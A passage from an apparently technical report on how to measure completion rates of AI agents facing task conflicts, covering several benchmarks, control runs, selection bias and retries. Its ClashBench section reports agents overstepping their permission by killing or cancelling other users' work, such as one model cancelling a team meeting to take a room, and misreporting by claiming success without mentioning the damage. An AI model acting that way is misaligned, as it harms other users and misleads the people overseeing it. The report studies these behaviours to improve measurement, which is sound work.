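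Sarkar compared agents with no coordination, agents that locked a task while working on it, and agents that used locks and also shared a record of finished tasks. With 32 agents, the results were:

| | Completions that repeated finished work | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

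Locks alone didn't prevent most of the repeated work because they only stop two agents from doing the same task at the same time. Once the first agent finishes and releases the lock, another agent that doesn't know the task is done can start it again. This repetition wastes effort but isn't necessarily a conflict. The number of edits in which one agent's value replaces another's is a better measure of conflict.

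In a separate run with deliberately high contention, agents with locks made 192 conflicting edits and agents without coordination made 104, the reverse of the other run's result. Sarkar warns against comparing absolute counts between the two runs, and raw counts also depend on how much each group of agents did. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to generalise from either run about whether locks reduce conflicting edits.

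Scripts let Sarkar repeat the experiment exactly and rule out differences in coding skill. But they leave out much of what makes language-model agents hard to predict, such as long pauses for reasoning, misunderstandings and attempts to repair the damage. Sarkar says the effects will differ in size for real agents.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) uses both scripted and live agents. Its benchmark, NP-Bench, compares agents with no coordination, agents warned when a teammate touches a relevant file, and agents that follow a plan made in advance. The plan assigns each agent its own files and sets the merge order.

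In nine scripted scenarios, the combined work merged cleanly and passed its check in one scenario without coordination, in four with warnings and in all nine with the plan. One of the nine was a control with unrelated tasks, and it succeeded under all three arrangements. The eight scenarios designed to cause conflict therefore all failed without coordination.

Muku also had between 2 and 32 scripted agents rewrite the same file. Without coordination, *n* agents produced *n* − 1 merge conflicts, because the first change merged cleanly and each later one conflicted with it. For the run with 32 agents, a tester would report 31 conflicts by counting failed merges, but 496 by counting pairs of agents that edited the same file. Warnings didn't help, because they arrived after the agents had made their edits.

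The main test with live agents was a change to an invoice program. One agent replaced a field called "amount", in dollars, with "amountCents", in whole cents. Another agent, working on its own copy, wrote code to add up the invoices. The two changes merged without a textual conflict, but the total was wrong unless the second agent had adapted to the new field. Without coordination, the work failed in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, all five with Claude Haiku 4.5 and all five with GPT-5-Codex. With the plan, it succeeded in 15 runs with Opus, three with Haiku and five with GPT-5-Codex.

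The zeros are weak evidence about the models' ability because, as Muku points out, the second agent's copy lacked information that it needed and that no amount of skill could have recovered. The plan supplied that information in full, while the warnings were deliberately vague and did no better than no coordination. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of planning ahead from the benefit of more precise information. Muku also wrote the scenarios by hand and told the planner in advance which files each task would touch, though users often don't know this.

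### Generating conflicts automatically

Writing conflicts by hand is slow, and a language model asked to invent them may produce tasks that are impossible or that give away the answer. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into small steps to avoid this. The software first plans a workplace, its agents and their permissions. For each task, it sets the fact that settles the dispute, such as the true state of a server, before creating the screenshots that contain the evidence. It then runs a reference solution in a test environment and derives the grading checks from what that solution changed. Each task therefore has at least one solution that meets its requirements.

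The researchers used this method to make 600 tasks in 20 fields of work, with 16 kinds of conflict. In a typical case, another agent relies on old data and reports that a software update succeeded, while the dashboard shows the servers failing. The agent under test has to find out which is right, reverse the update and complete any handover. In their main comparison of 15 models, the best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 28.7% of tasks. It met 66.8% of the requirements on average, but an agent passes a task only if it meets every one.

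Conflict is only part of what makes these tasks hard. GPT-6 Astra passed 35.2% of the tasks with the shortest reference solutions and 18.6% of those with the longest. The set contains no matching tasks without a conflict, so the pass rate can't show how much difficulty the conflict adds. Lai and colleagues compared tasks that required the agent to resolve a conflict with tasks that only required it to investigate one. Pass rates were 11.0% for resolving and 28.1% for investigating, and the gap was 18.2 percentage points after adjusting for the tasks' position in each series. The evidence for this gap is borderline (p = 0.052), and the comparison measures the difficulty added by having to repair a conflict rather than by its presence.

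When the researchers switched the model that wrote the tasks from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Claude Sonnet 5, the reference solutions became longer and pass rates fell, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. So the benchmark is better evidence of how models compare in these situations than of how often any model would succeed at work.

The other agents in *CLASHarness* appear only as messages, logs and changes to files, so they can't answer a question, back down or make a second mistake in response to the first. The agent under test is also told in its instructions that the accounts contradict each other. In the earlier canary example, neither agent had this hint, and noticing the problem was most of the difficulty. Some of the generated disputes concern a mistaken report, and these are conflicts, in the sense of one agent spoiling another's work, only if someone has acted on the report.

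### Why a guaranteed conflict has no natural frequency

How often conflicts cause failures in real use depends on how often conflicts arise and how often agents fail when one does. If every task in a test always produces a conflict, the test can measure only how often agents fail once a conflict has arisen.

Agents without coordination failed 87% of the trials that Lyu and colleagues ran. Suppose one company's agents run into conflicts like those in the trials in 1% of their paired tasks, and another's in 20%. If both companies' agents fail in 87% of these conflicts, the conflicts would spoil about 0.9% of paired tasks at the first company and 17% at the second. Running more trials wouldn't show which company's situation applies, because the trials don't measure how often conflicts occur in practice.

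The design of a test can determine the conflict rate it measures. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents planned a data system together. Each wrote one part of the plan and read all four. When nothing prevented agents from saving work based on old versions, 590 of 639 saves (92%) relied on a part that had since changed. The rate was between 90% and 94% in each of eight fields, from healthcare to computer games. Khan attributes this consistency to the test's design, in which four agents always wrote at once and read each other's parts, rather than to a general law about agents that plan together. If each agent had read and written only its own part, the rate would have been zero.

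In another of Khan's experiments, four agents repeatedly wrote to the same item, and each write replaced the previous one. In all 480 trials, exactly 10 of every 40 contributions survived. Khan reports no statistical test because the experiment's rules determined this result in advance.

The same reasoning applies to tasks that conflict often but not always. The 77.3% in *CooperBench* depends on how closely related the features in each pool are. Choosing features from distant parts of each program could have made the figure much lower with the same agents.

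Even the failure rate once a conflict has arisen may not be the same in ordinary use. Muku's invoice task withheld information that every agent needed, whereas the agents in *CooperBench* could ask each other questions. Real conflicts may be easier or harder than those in either test. A company that has found conflicts in its own logs can reduce this uncertainty by rebuilding a random sample of them as test tasks, with the files, permissions and means of communication its agents had at the time.

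## Adding ordinary tasks and control runs

Even realistic conflict tasks cover only part of what agents do, so a tester who wants an overall completion rate also needs ordinary tasks. The hypothetical system from the first section completes 30% of conflict tasks and 95% of ordinary ones. The 95% is useful only if the ordinary tasks resemble everyday work. Conflict may not account for the whole gap of 65 percentage points, because the conflict tasks may be harder for other reasons. To measure the effect of conflict, the tester needs control runs, which repeat the conflict tasks with the possibility of conflict removed.

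### Where ordinary tasks come from

Usage logs are the most direct source of ordinary tasks. *Trace2Eval* (2026) sampled about 20,000 sessions from the traffic of online coding agents in June and July 2026. It identified 14,603 as coding work, picked 300 whose mix of requests resembled the whole, and kept 129 as test tasks after a second round of selection.

That selection also favoured tasks hard enough to reveal differences between agents, which helps when comparing them but lowers the measured completion rate on ordinary tasks. Suppose 60% of everyday requests are easy, and a system completes 99% of those and 80% of the rest. Its completion rate in everyday use is 91.4%, but a tester who screens out the easy requests will report 80%.

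Some logged tasks will have involved a conflict, or a chance of one, that disappears when the tester rebuilds the task for a single agent in a fresh environment. The tester should therefore check logged tasks against the rule that defines the conflict tasks, and put only those that don't meet it in the ordinary stratum.

Existing test suites take less work to use because they come with working environments and automatic checks, but they can differ from real use. The widely used SWE-bench asks agents to resolve problems that people reported on GitHub, and *Trace2Eval* found that its tasks don't match the online traffic. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) found a similar mismatch between such tasks and 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming tools. Engineers in those sessions also asked questions about the code, planned and reviewed, and they often switched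 between these activities. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of recorded coding-agent use, points out that some suites restrict the agent's tools. This matters in a conflict test because an agent's tools determine which shared resources it can reach.

A third option is to imitate real use. For *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), researchers analysed the categories and structure of internal requests and built new tasks with a similar mix. They started each task from a real code change or business scenario and rewrote it as an informal request, so the published tasks contain no user's own words. Such tasks match real use only in the properties the designers measured. If nobody measured how often tasks share files, the new tasks could share files far more or far less often than real ones.

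### Comparing candidate tasks with production traffic

Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, compared five candidate workloads with real traffic. The traffic consisted of about 2.2 million requests that agents sent to one deployment of the language model GLM-5.3 over four days. For each request, they knew only the input and output lengths in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

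They measured resemblance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares the share of requests up to a given length in each of the two data sets. The distance is the largest difference between these shares at any length, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Candidate workload | Distance, output length | Distance, input length |
|:--|--:|--:|
| HWE-Bench | 0.044 | 0.135 |
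| DeepSWE | 0.081 | 0.161 |
| CyberGym | 0.133 | 0.140 |
| HANDBOOK | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| WEKA | 0.212 | 0.223 |

WEKA is a public record of agent traffic. The researchers produced the other four candidates by running agents on benchmarks with the same model. For comparison, they also measured the distance between the first four-day period of real traffic and a second one, which was only 0.02 to 0.06. Only HWE-Bench's output lengths came that close to the real traffic, and no candidate matched it on both measures. The true distances may be somewhat larger, because the researchers had to sort the lengths into 20 broad ranges.

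HWE-Bench consists of repairs to hardware designs, so its close match in length is weak evidence that its tasks resemble what the users were doing. Token lengths also don't measure how many agents worked at once or what they shared. A tester interested in conflict could apply the same method to task duration, the number of files each agent reads and the number of agents running at once. The comparison should use sessions from the deployment in question, because the JetBrains study found that sessions in three public collections differed markedly.

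Recorded sessions can't simply replace ordinary tasks in such a test. When Gretz and colleagues replay a session, the model receives the tool results from the original recording, so if another agent has changed a file in the meantime, the replayed agent doesn't see the change.

### Control runs

Suppose the hypothetical system completes 40% of its conflict tasks when nothing can conflict. Conflict then accounts for only 10 points of the 65-point gap, and the rest comes from the tasks being harder. If it completes 90%, conflict accounts for 60 points.

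One control gives both jobs to a single agent, as Khatua and colleagues did in *CooperBench*. This keeps the total work the same, but the agent has a longer job and knows everything about both halves. The difference from the two-agent result therefore reflects the whole effect of dividing the work, including communication and merging.

Another control runs the agents one after the other, as Lyu and colleagues did in *CoAgent*. Each agent keeps its own job, but the second works on files that the first has already changed. This may make the second agent's job easier or harder, so the tester should run both orders.

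Running tasks one at a time also takes longer, so a time limit can ruin the comparison. *AOS-Bench*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests how well an agent system handles many tasks on one machine. In its harder setting, with 20 tasks and four hours, a system running GLM-5.3 scored 44.4% when it chose how many tasks to work on at once. When it had to work on one task at a time, it scored 28.6% and never started 73% of the tasks. Treating the one-at-a-time run as a conflict-free control would wrongly suggest that conflict improves results. Extending the limit to ten hours closed only 26% of the gap, so a tester should check how many tasks started before using such a run as a control.

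Control runs also need to be repeated. Gretz and colleagues had agents attempt 40 tasks from each of two benchmarks a second time. The typical session used about as much input as before, but sessions at the 95th percentile used up to 4.98 times as much. With this much variation, a single run with a conflict and a single run without one can easily differ by chance.

### The same task with and without a fault

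The third kind of control keeps the task and removes only the disturbance. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang et al., 2026) did this with 43 tasks in a simulated home, such as putting an object in a cabinet and closing the door. Each task ran once normally and once with a fault. In 15 tasks, the fault was a command that returned a success message but had no effect. In another 14, it was out-of-date information about an action's result, and in the last 14, it was an unavailable function that a later step needed.

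The researchers compared their own system, which checks the effect of every action, with one that only forwards commands. Both received the same fixed list of proposed actions for each task, so differences in the results could not come from a model choosing another plan.

| | Forwarding only | With checks |
|:--|--:|--:|
| Completed, normal | 43 of 43 | 43 of 43 |
| Completed, with fault | 14 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
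| Completed, both halves pooled | 57 of 86 | 57 of 86 |
| Wrongly reported as complete, with fault | 15 of 43 | 0 of 43 |
| Called an unavailable function, with fault | 14 of 43 | 0 of 43 |

Both systems have a pooled completion rate of 66.3%. This figure does not show that the rate falls from 100% to 32.6% when a fault occurs, or that the forwarding system wrongly reported success in 15 tasks. A tester who relied on the systems' own reports would get a more misleading result, crediting the forwarding system with 72 completions out of 86 and the more careful system with 57.

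Li and colleagues report the halves separately and choose not to combine their studies into one success rate. They point out that rerunning a task under a fault doesn't create an independent task, so the 86 runs provide less information than 86 different tasks would.

The 32.6% rate is a result of the test's design. With a fixed list of actions, only the 14 tasks with out-of-date information could still succeed. The rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many tasks the researchers gave that fault.

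The disturbance in these runs is a fault. Out-of-date information resembles a stale read, and an unavailable function resembles a locked resource, but unlike a rival agent, a fault has no work to lose and doesn't react to what the agent does. To adapt the design to conflicts, a tester can keep both agents in the control run and give the second one a separate copy of the shared resource. In the web shop example, agent B would still change the server's address, but in a settings file that agent A never uses. The machine then carries much the same load in both runs, and the main difference is whether the agents can interfere with each other.

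### Separate trials and shared runs

A tester can mix conflict tasks and ordinary tasks in two ways. The first is to run separate trials, in which each task or pair of agents gets its own fresh environment. Adding more conflict tasks then can't change how often the ordinary ones succeed, because the two kinds of task share only a results table.

In a shared run, all the tasks use the same machine, files or locks at the same time. A conflict task that deadlocks while holding a database lock can make an ordinary task time out. The completion rate on ordinary tasks then depends on the conflict share *w*, and so may the rate on conflict tasks. The formula for the pooled rate becomes

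pooled rate at *w* = *w* × (conflict rate at *w*) + (1 − *w*) × (ordinary rate at *w*).

Suppose the hypothetical system works on 20 tasks in one shared run. Each conflict task has a 5% chance of causing any given ordinary task to fail, independently of the others. With *k* conflict tasks in the run, the completion rate for ordinary tasks is 95% × 0.95^*k*. For simplicity, the completion rate for conflict tasks stays at 30%.

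| | 1 conflict task in 20 | 10 conflict tasks in 20 |
|:--|--:|--:|
| Ordinary rate, separate trials | 95% | 95% |
| Ordinary rate, shared run | 90.3% | 56.9% |
| Pooled rate, separate trials | 91.8% | 62.5% |
| Pooled rate, shared run | 87.2% | 43.4% |

Suppose the tester has only the shared run with ten conflict tasks and wants the pooled rate for a deployment where 5% of tasks are conflict tasks. Putting the measured rates into the original formula gives 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 56.9% ≈ 55.5%. The correct figure is 87.2%, because there would be much less interference with the ordinary tasks at the lower share. Using the rates from separate trials would give 91.8%, which is closer but too high. To get the right answer, the tester has to measure both rates in a shared run with the intended mix.

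Matching the deployment's share of conflict tasks isn't always enough. A run of 100 tasks with the same 5% share contains five conflict tasks instead of one. Under the same assumptions, the completion rate on ordinary tasks falls to 73.5% and the pooled rate to 71.3%. The shared run should therefore also have as many tasks active at once as the deployment does.

### A shared workload: AOS-Bench

*AOS-Bench* uses shared runs, although its designers didn't set out to create conflicts. One agent system receives tasks over time on a machine with four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. It decides when to start each task and can hand tasks to sub-agents. The medium tier has ten workloads of ten moderately demanding tasks each, with a limit of 150 minutes. The heavy tier has five workloads of 20 tasks, half of them much more demanding, with a limit of 240 minutes. Zhu and colleagues also ran each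 task alone for comparison.

When a shared run ends, a checking program for each task inspects the final shared files and scores the task from 0 to 1. The result is the average score over all tasks, so it includes partial credit and isn't strictly a completion rate. Tasks the system never worked on normally score zero. The researchers give no credit for anything finished after memory use first exceeds 8 GiB, and they exclude 11 tasks whose checks didn't work reliably.

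| System's model | Medium, alone | Medium, shared | Heavy, alone | Heavy, shared |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 74.3% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 54.4% | 58.1% | 35.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% | 44.4% |

All five systems scored lower in the shared runs, but these losses don't measure conflict. In the heavy tier, most of the loss came from tasks that the system never started, didn't finish in time or finished after exceeding the memory limit. The instructions also differed, since only those for the shared runs described a stream of tasks and called for the agent to finish as many as possible.

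One task's memory use can affect the other tasks. One heavy workload contained a task that needed about 5 GiB on its own, so almost any work alongside it exceeded the memory limit. That workload accounted for six of the twelve memory overruns in the tier. The machine didn't enforce the limit, so later tasks lost credit under the scoring rule whether or not anything had stopped them.

A shared run's result depends on when tasks arrive as well as on the task mix. When the researchers released the same heavy tasks all at once instead of over an hour, GLM-5.3's score fell from 44.4% to 29.9%, and the number of trials with an overrun rose from two to seven out of 15.

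The clearest conflict in *AOS-Bench* was accidental. Three tasks from existing suites each required the agent to write its answer to "result.txt" in the same folder. Each task worked alone, but five medium workloads contained two of them, and the file could hold only one answer when the checks ran. In 75 trials, the two tasks never both passed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered each system's score in the medium tier by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points. Correcting for it would turn Claude Opus 5's loss of 1.8 points into a gain. Testers who combine ordinary tasks in a shared run should therefore check for such collisions first, so that they don't include conflict tasks by mistake.

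Sharing can also raise scores. All five systems scored zero on one task when it ran alone, but between 13% and 40% in shared runs. The researchers suspect that files from other tasks helped, though they haven't confirmed it.

Zhu and colleagues also searched the records of 390 shared trials for signs of competition over resources. They found messages about full disks in 56 trials, exhausted process or file limits in 47, file locks in 29 and network ports in 12. They do not treat the 29 lock matches as a 7.4% conflict rate, because a match could be a real conflict, a problem that the agent solved without harm, or text that it produced while reasoning about what might have gone wrong. In one set of 15 trials, phrases about running out of memory appeared 1,807 times, yet the researchers confirmed no more than three terminations from lack of memory in the entire study. A search for these messages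 would also miss the collisions over "result.txt".

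## Deciding what counts as a completed task and which runs count

In *AOS-Bench*, the two tasks that shared "result.txt" never both passed, because Zhu and colleagues checked the files only after the whole run had ended. If they had checked each answer as soon as the agent wrote it, both tasks could have passed. A completion rate therefore depends on what the tester checks and when, which candidate tasks they keep, and which runs they count. These decisions can change the rates for conflict tasks and ordinary tasks before anyone combines them.

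### Completing a task at another task's expense

The definition of completion matters most when one task can succeed by ruining another. In each of the 268 cases in *ClashBench*, a user asks the agent under test to do a task that needs something another task, the incumbent, is already using. In one case, the agent has to start a training job on a graphics processor that is running a live model server. In another, it has to book an eight-seat room, but a recurring team meeting holds the only suitable one. The agent can remove the incumbent, but nobody has given it permission to.

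Computer resources account for 248 of the cases, and everyday ones such as meeting rooms for the other 20. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, built the cases. Xie and colleagues kept a case only if four checks confirmed that the incumbent was what obstructed the requested task:

1. The requested task succeeds when the resource is free.
2. The incumbent runs properly and demonstrably holds the resource.
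3. The same requested task fails, stalls or falls short of its required performance while the incumbent holds the resource.
4. The requested task succeeds again after the incumbent releases the resource.

Without these checks, a tester could mistake a faulty task for a conflict. A requested task with an error in its own script would fail the first check. If the incumbent's setup had permanently damaged the machine, the requested task would fail the fourth.

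The researchers tested 17 models in three agent programs (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode), in 30 combinations. After each run, one automatic check tested whether the requested task had succeeded and another tested whether the incumbent was still healthy. In 44.5% of valid runs, the requested task succeeded but the incumbent failed. This share ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code. In the meeting-room case, Qwen3.8-Max cancelled the team meeting, took the room, and reported only that it had booked the client meeting and sent the invitations.

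A score based only on the requested task counts all of these runs as successes. The requested task can succeed with the incumbent intact or with the incumbent ruined, so

requested-task rate = (rate at which the requested task succeeds and the incumbent survives) + 44.5%.

Whatever the requested-task rate is, a tester who also requires the incumbent to survive will report a figure 44.5 percentage points lower.

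The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one system finishes the requested task in 80 of 100 runs but ruins the incumbent in 60 of those 80, while another finishes it in 50 and ruins the incumbent in 10 of those 50. The first system leads 80% to 50% if only the requested task counts, but the second leads 40% to 20% if the incumbent must also survive.

The 44.5% also depends on the mix of conflicts in the task set. Agents completed the requested task at the incumbent's expense in 54.5% of runs with locks and leases, but in only 13.9% of runs where the tasks competed for capacity such as processor time or bandwidth. Xie and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and say it does not estimate how often such incidents happen in use.

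Instructions also change the result, but less than one might expect. When the researchers asked agents to avoid affecting existing work, the agents still completed their task by disrupting the incumbent in 38.2% of runs. Telling agents that they were authorised to stop local processes raised the rate by about six percentage points. When the user has given that permission, the tester has to decide whether a stopped incumbent still counts as a failure.

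The agents' own reports are a poor basis for scoring here too. The researchers examined runs in which an agent deliberately interfered with the incumbent and completed the requested task to the incumbent's detriment. In 31.9% of these runs, the final answer reported success without mentioning the conflict or what the agent had done about it.

Checking only outcomes misses failed attempts. A language model that read the records flagged deliberate interference in 57.1% of runs, but only 44.5% ended with the requested task done and the incumbent ruined. The difference was largest when both tasks needed the same name, such as a port number or a file path. Agents deliberately interfered in 84.0% of those runs, but completed the requested task and ruined the incumbent in 48.6%. A tester concerned with safety should therefore record attempts separately from completions.

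### Scoring every task and the final state

A run should count as completed only if every affected task did what it was supposed to do and the shared files, servers or calendars ended up in an acceptable state. In the canary example, checking each task separately could pass both agents even though the cluster ended up with a faulty copy. *CooperBench* avoids this problem by testing both features on the merged code.

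Checking only the final state can miss temporary damage. In one *ClashBench* run, GLM-5.3 paused the incumbent's processes to free processor time and resumed them later. A resumed incumbent may look healthy at the end even though it lost time. If delays matter in the deployment, the tester should also record when each task finished and whether anything interrupted it.

Some conflicts make it impossible for both tasks to succeed. The 20 everyday cases in *ClashBench* are of this type, since two groups can't both have the only suitable room. Xie and colleagues think an agent in this position is right to explain the conflict and let the user decide. But if the tester counts that as a failure, even an ideal agent will score zero on these cases. Counting it as a success would let an agent score well by stopping at every obstacle, including those it could have worked around.

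It is better to count these runs separately. A tester could report how often the agent completed the work without harm, how often it correctly stopped and asked, and how often it did neither. The tester could then state which of these the completion rate includes. Of the runs where agents told the user about the conflict, they left the decision to the user in 19.4% and interfered before the user could decide in 65.6%.

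### Keeping tasks because a system failed them

Testers often try out candidate tasks and keep those that some system failed, since a task that every system completes can't distinguish between them. In a conflict test, they might run many pairs of tasks and keep the pairs in which the agents clashed. Selecting tasks this way lowers every system's score, but it usually lowers the score of the system used for selection the most. Part of that extra drop comes from tasks the system failed by chance, and that part disappears when the system runs again.

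Suppose systems X and Y are equally good overall. Each has a 90% chance of completing a task that is easy for it and a 20% chance of completing one that is hard for it. A tester runs X once on 1,000 candidate tasks and keeps the ones X fails.

| Type of task | Candidates | Expected number kept |
|:--|--:|--:|
| Easy for both | 700 | 70 |
| Hard for both | 100 | 80 |
| Hard only for X | 100 | 80 |
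| Hard only for Y | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 |

On all 1,000 tasks, both systems have a completion rate of 76%. On the 240 kept tasks, X scored 0% in the selection run because the tester kept only the tasks X failed. If X runs again on the same tasks, its expected rate is 43%, while Y's is 64%. The rise from 0% to 43% comes from tasks that X failed by bad luck. Repeating the runs will not close the remaining gap to 76%, because the kept tasks are harder than the full set, especially for X.

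*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of selection in a benchmark of 544 simple questions that measures how reliably models answer them. Kelly and colleagues wrote families of four related prompts from seed questions. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five named models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so each question had 20 chances to produce an error. Even if every model had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would have a 64% chance of passing this filter (1 − 0.95^20).

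Many of the selected errors should therefore have been occasional. Consistent with this, the best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, though the models may also have improved since the selection in May and June 2026. Because of the filter, the remaining 2% to 4% does not estimate how often these models fail on simple questions in general.

New questions could again be filtered for difficulty. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the launch included a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models. The winning tasks may help find weaknesses, but a failure rate on them would be even less informative about everyday questions.

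Other filters are much stricter. For Humanity's Last Exam, an older set of expert-level questions, the makers removed every question that any of the tested models answered correctly (Texas A&M University, 2026). By design, those models therefore scored zero on the remaining questions in the selection runs.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how such filtering affected an earlier generation of language models. They used a procedure that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each example, then removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right. They repeated the filtering with 18 models on four data sets.

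In one test, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the researchers filtered the set with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The ranking also changed depending on which model the researchers used as the filter.

When the researchers filtered tasks with a model's own base version, that model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Bad luck in a single run can't fully explain this, because they trained the tested copy separately from the one used for filtering. The two copies shared weaknesses, so a tester who selects conflict tasks with one version of a model should expect related versions to do worse on them than other models of similar ability.

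Filtering also disproportionately kept examples whose correct answer the human annotators disagreed on. The equivalent in an agent test is a task with a faulty check, which filtering always keeps because no system can pass it. If 20 such tasks were added to the 1,000 candidates in the example above, they would make up about 2% of the candidates but almost 8% of the kept tasks.

Luck also inflates scores that are picked out for being high. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that it added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top systems' scores on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, about 0.9 points too high by this estimate. They tested their correction by ranking the systems on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. It reduced the average error in the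 top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The same thing can happen when a tester tries ten coordination methods on 100 conflict tasks and reports the score of the best. Rerunning that method on the same 100 tasks removes the luck of individual runs, but the tasks may still happen to suit it. The tester should score the chosen method on new tasks.

Selecting conflict tasks by whether they create a conflict avoids most of these problems. *ClashBench* does this with four checks that don't depend on whether any tested agent handles the conflict badly. If a tester does select tasks because agents failed them, the published score should at least come from new runs. The tester should also name the systems used for selection and report the number of candidate tasks.

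### Invalid runs and retries

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a container that never starts. Xie and colleagues counted a run only if the environment started, the incumbent was healthy at the beginning, the software recorded the whole run, both automatic checks finished, and the agent had no access to hidden files. They excluded all other runs instead of treating them as safe, which is reasonable because a crashed check is no evidence that the agent behaved well.

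But in a conflict test, the agents themselves can make a run invalid. An agent that fills the disk may crash the check as well, and one that kills other processes may stop the program that records the run. Suppose the hypothetical system from the first section completes 300 of 1,000 conflict tasks, and 100 of its 700 failures crash the check. Leaving out those 100 runs raises the completion rate from 30% to 33.3%. The rate on ordinary tasks, where such crashes are rare, hardly changes, so the measured effect of conflict shrinks.

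A tester can reduce this bias by excluding runs only for faults that occurred before the agent's first action or clearly came from outside the run. Any other crash should count as a failure. The tester should also report the number of excluded runs separately for conflict tasks and ordinary tasks.

Retries can have a much larger effect. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a system that completes a task with probability *p* on each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of completing it within *k* attempts. For the hypothetical system, this gives:

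| Attempts allowed | Conflict tasks | Ordinary tasks | Gap in points |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 1 | 30.0% | 95.0% | 65.0 |
| 2 | 51.0% | 99.8% | 48.8 |
| 3 | 65.7% | 99.99% | 34.3 |
| 6 | 88.2% | 100.0% | 11.8 |

Lyu and colleagues allowed up to five retries in their trials, which corresponds to the last row if every retry is a fresh attempt at the whole task. In a test set with a conflict share of 50%, these retries alone would raise the pooled rate from 62.5% to 94.1%.

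These figures are probably too optimistic for real conflicts. An agent that misunderstands a conflict is likely to misunderstand it again, and if the same 70% of conflict tasks fail every time, retries don't help. A second attempt may also start with damage left by the first, such as an unreleased lock. The tester should restore the environment before each retry if the deployment does, and otherwise leave it as it is.

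Retries belong in the test if the product makes them automatically, since its users benefit from them too. Their time and cost should then count as part of the run. But if a tester suspects equipment faults and reruns each failed task once, without rerunning the successful ones, a system with a true completion rate of 60% will appear to complete 84% of its tasks. The tester should decide in advance which faults justify a rerun, and apply the same rule to successful runs.

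Repeated runs can also make the requirement stricter if a system must succeed consistently. Kelly and colleagues report that their five best models reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, the average was 85.8%. If a conflict task has a 30% chance of completion, the chance of at least one success in four independent attempts is 76%, while the chance of four successes is under 1%.

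### Excluding broken tasks

A task is also unsuitable for a test if its checks require something missing from the instructions. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, found many such tasks in *CooperBench* while testing Relic, a system in which agents turn recurring problems into shared rules that the software enforces. They excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 feature pairs as broken. Relic completed 371 of the remaining 469, or 79.1%.

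In one of the excluded features, a parameter is named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the tests. In another, the instructions require the agent to handle an error, but the tests accept only a message with the exact words "Editing failed". Because *CooperBench* combines each feature with several others, 38 such problems affected 183 pairs.

The joint solutions that Khatua and colleagues wrote show that a programmer who knows the tests can satisfy them, but not that an agent, which sees only the instructions, can do the same.

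Some exclusions are easier to justify than others. Du and colleagues classify 111 of the pairs as having definite defects. In most of the others, the instructions allow more than one reasonable reading and the tests accept only one. A few pairs have contradictory requirements. For example, one feature of an image library must keep a file read-only when saving it under a new name, while its partner must make the new file writable by default. Two agents can't satisfy both requirements, however well they coordinate. A tester who kept this pair would count a flaw in the instructions as a failure to resolve a conflict.

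The researchers applied the same exclusions to every system they compared. Relic's closest competitor was a team with a lead agent, for which the makers of *CooperBench* had released results. The two systems compare as follows under different rules:

| Pairs counted | Relic | Team with a lead agent |
|:--|--:|--:|
| All 183 excluded | 371 of 469 (79.1%) | 349 of 469 (74.4%) |
| Only definite defects excluded\* | 383 of 535 (71.6%) | 378 of 535 (70.7%) |
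| No defects excluded\* | 388 of 616 (63.0%) | 391 of 616 (63.5%) |
| All 652, missing verdicts as failures | 388 of 652 (59.5%) | 403 of 652 (61.8%) |

\*These rows also leave out pairs for which Relic had no official verdict.

Relic's rate changes by almost 20 points from the first row to the last, and its lead of 4.7 points becomes a deficit of 2.3. Its rate could be anywhere from 56.9%, if all 183 excluded pairs counted as failures, to 85.0%, if all counted as successes. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The researchers report that Relic passed 21 of the excluded pairs, which would bring its total to 392 instead of 388, but the difference changes the rates by less than a point.

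The exclusions helped Relic more than the other systems. On the 183 excluded pairs, the team with a lead agent passed 54, a single agent passed 51 and two agents without a lead passed 52. Relic passed 21, failed 123 and had no verdict on 39. The model may explain part of this difference, since Relic used Claude Opus 4.6 and the other three used GPT-5.5. One model may be better at guessing what a test expects.

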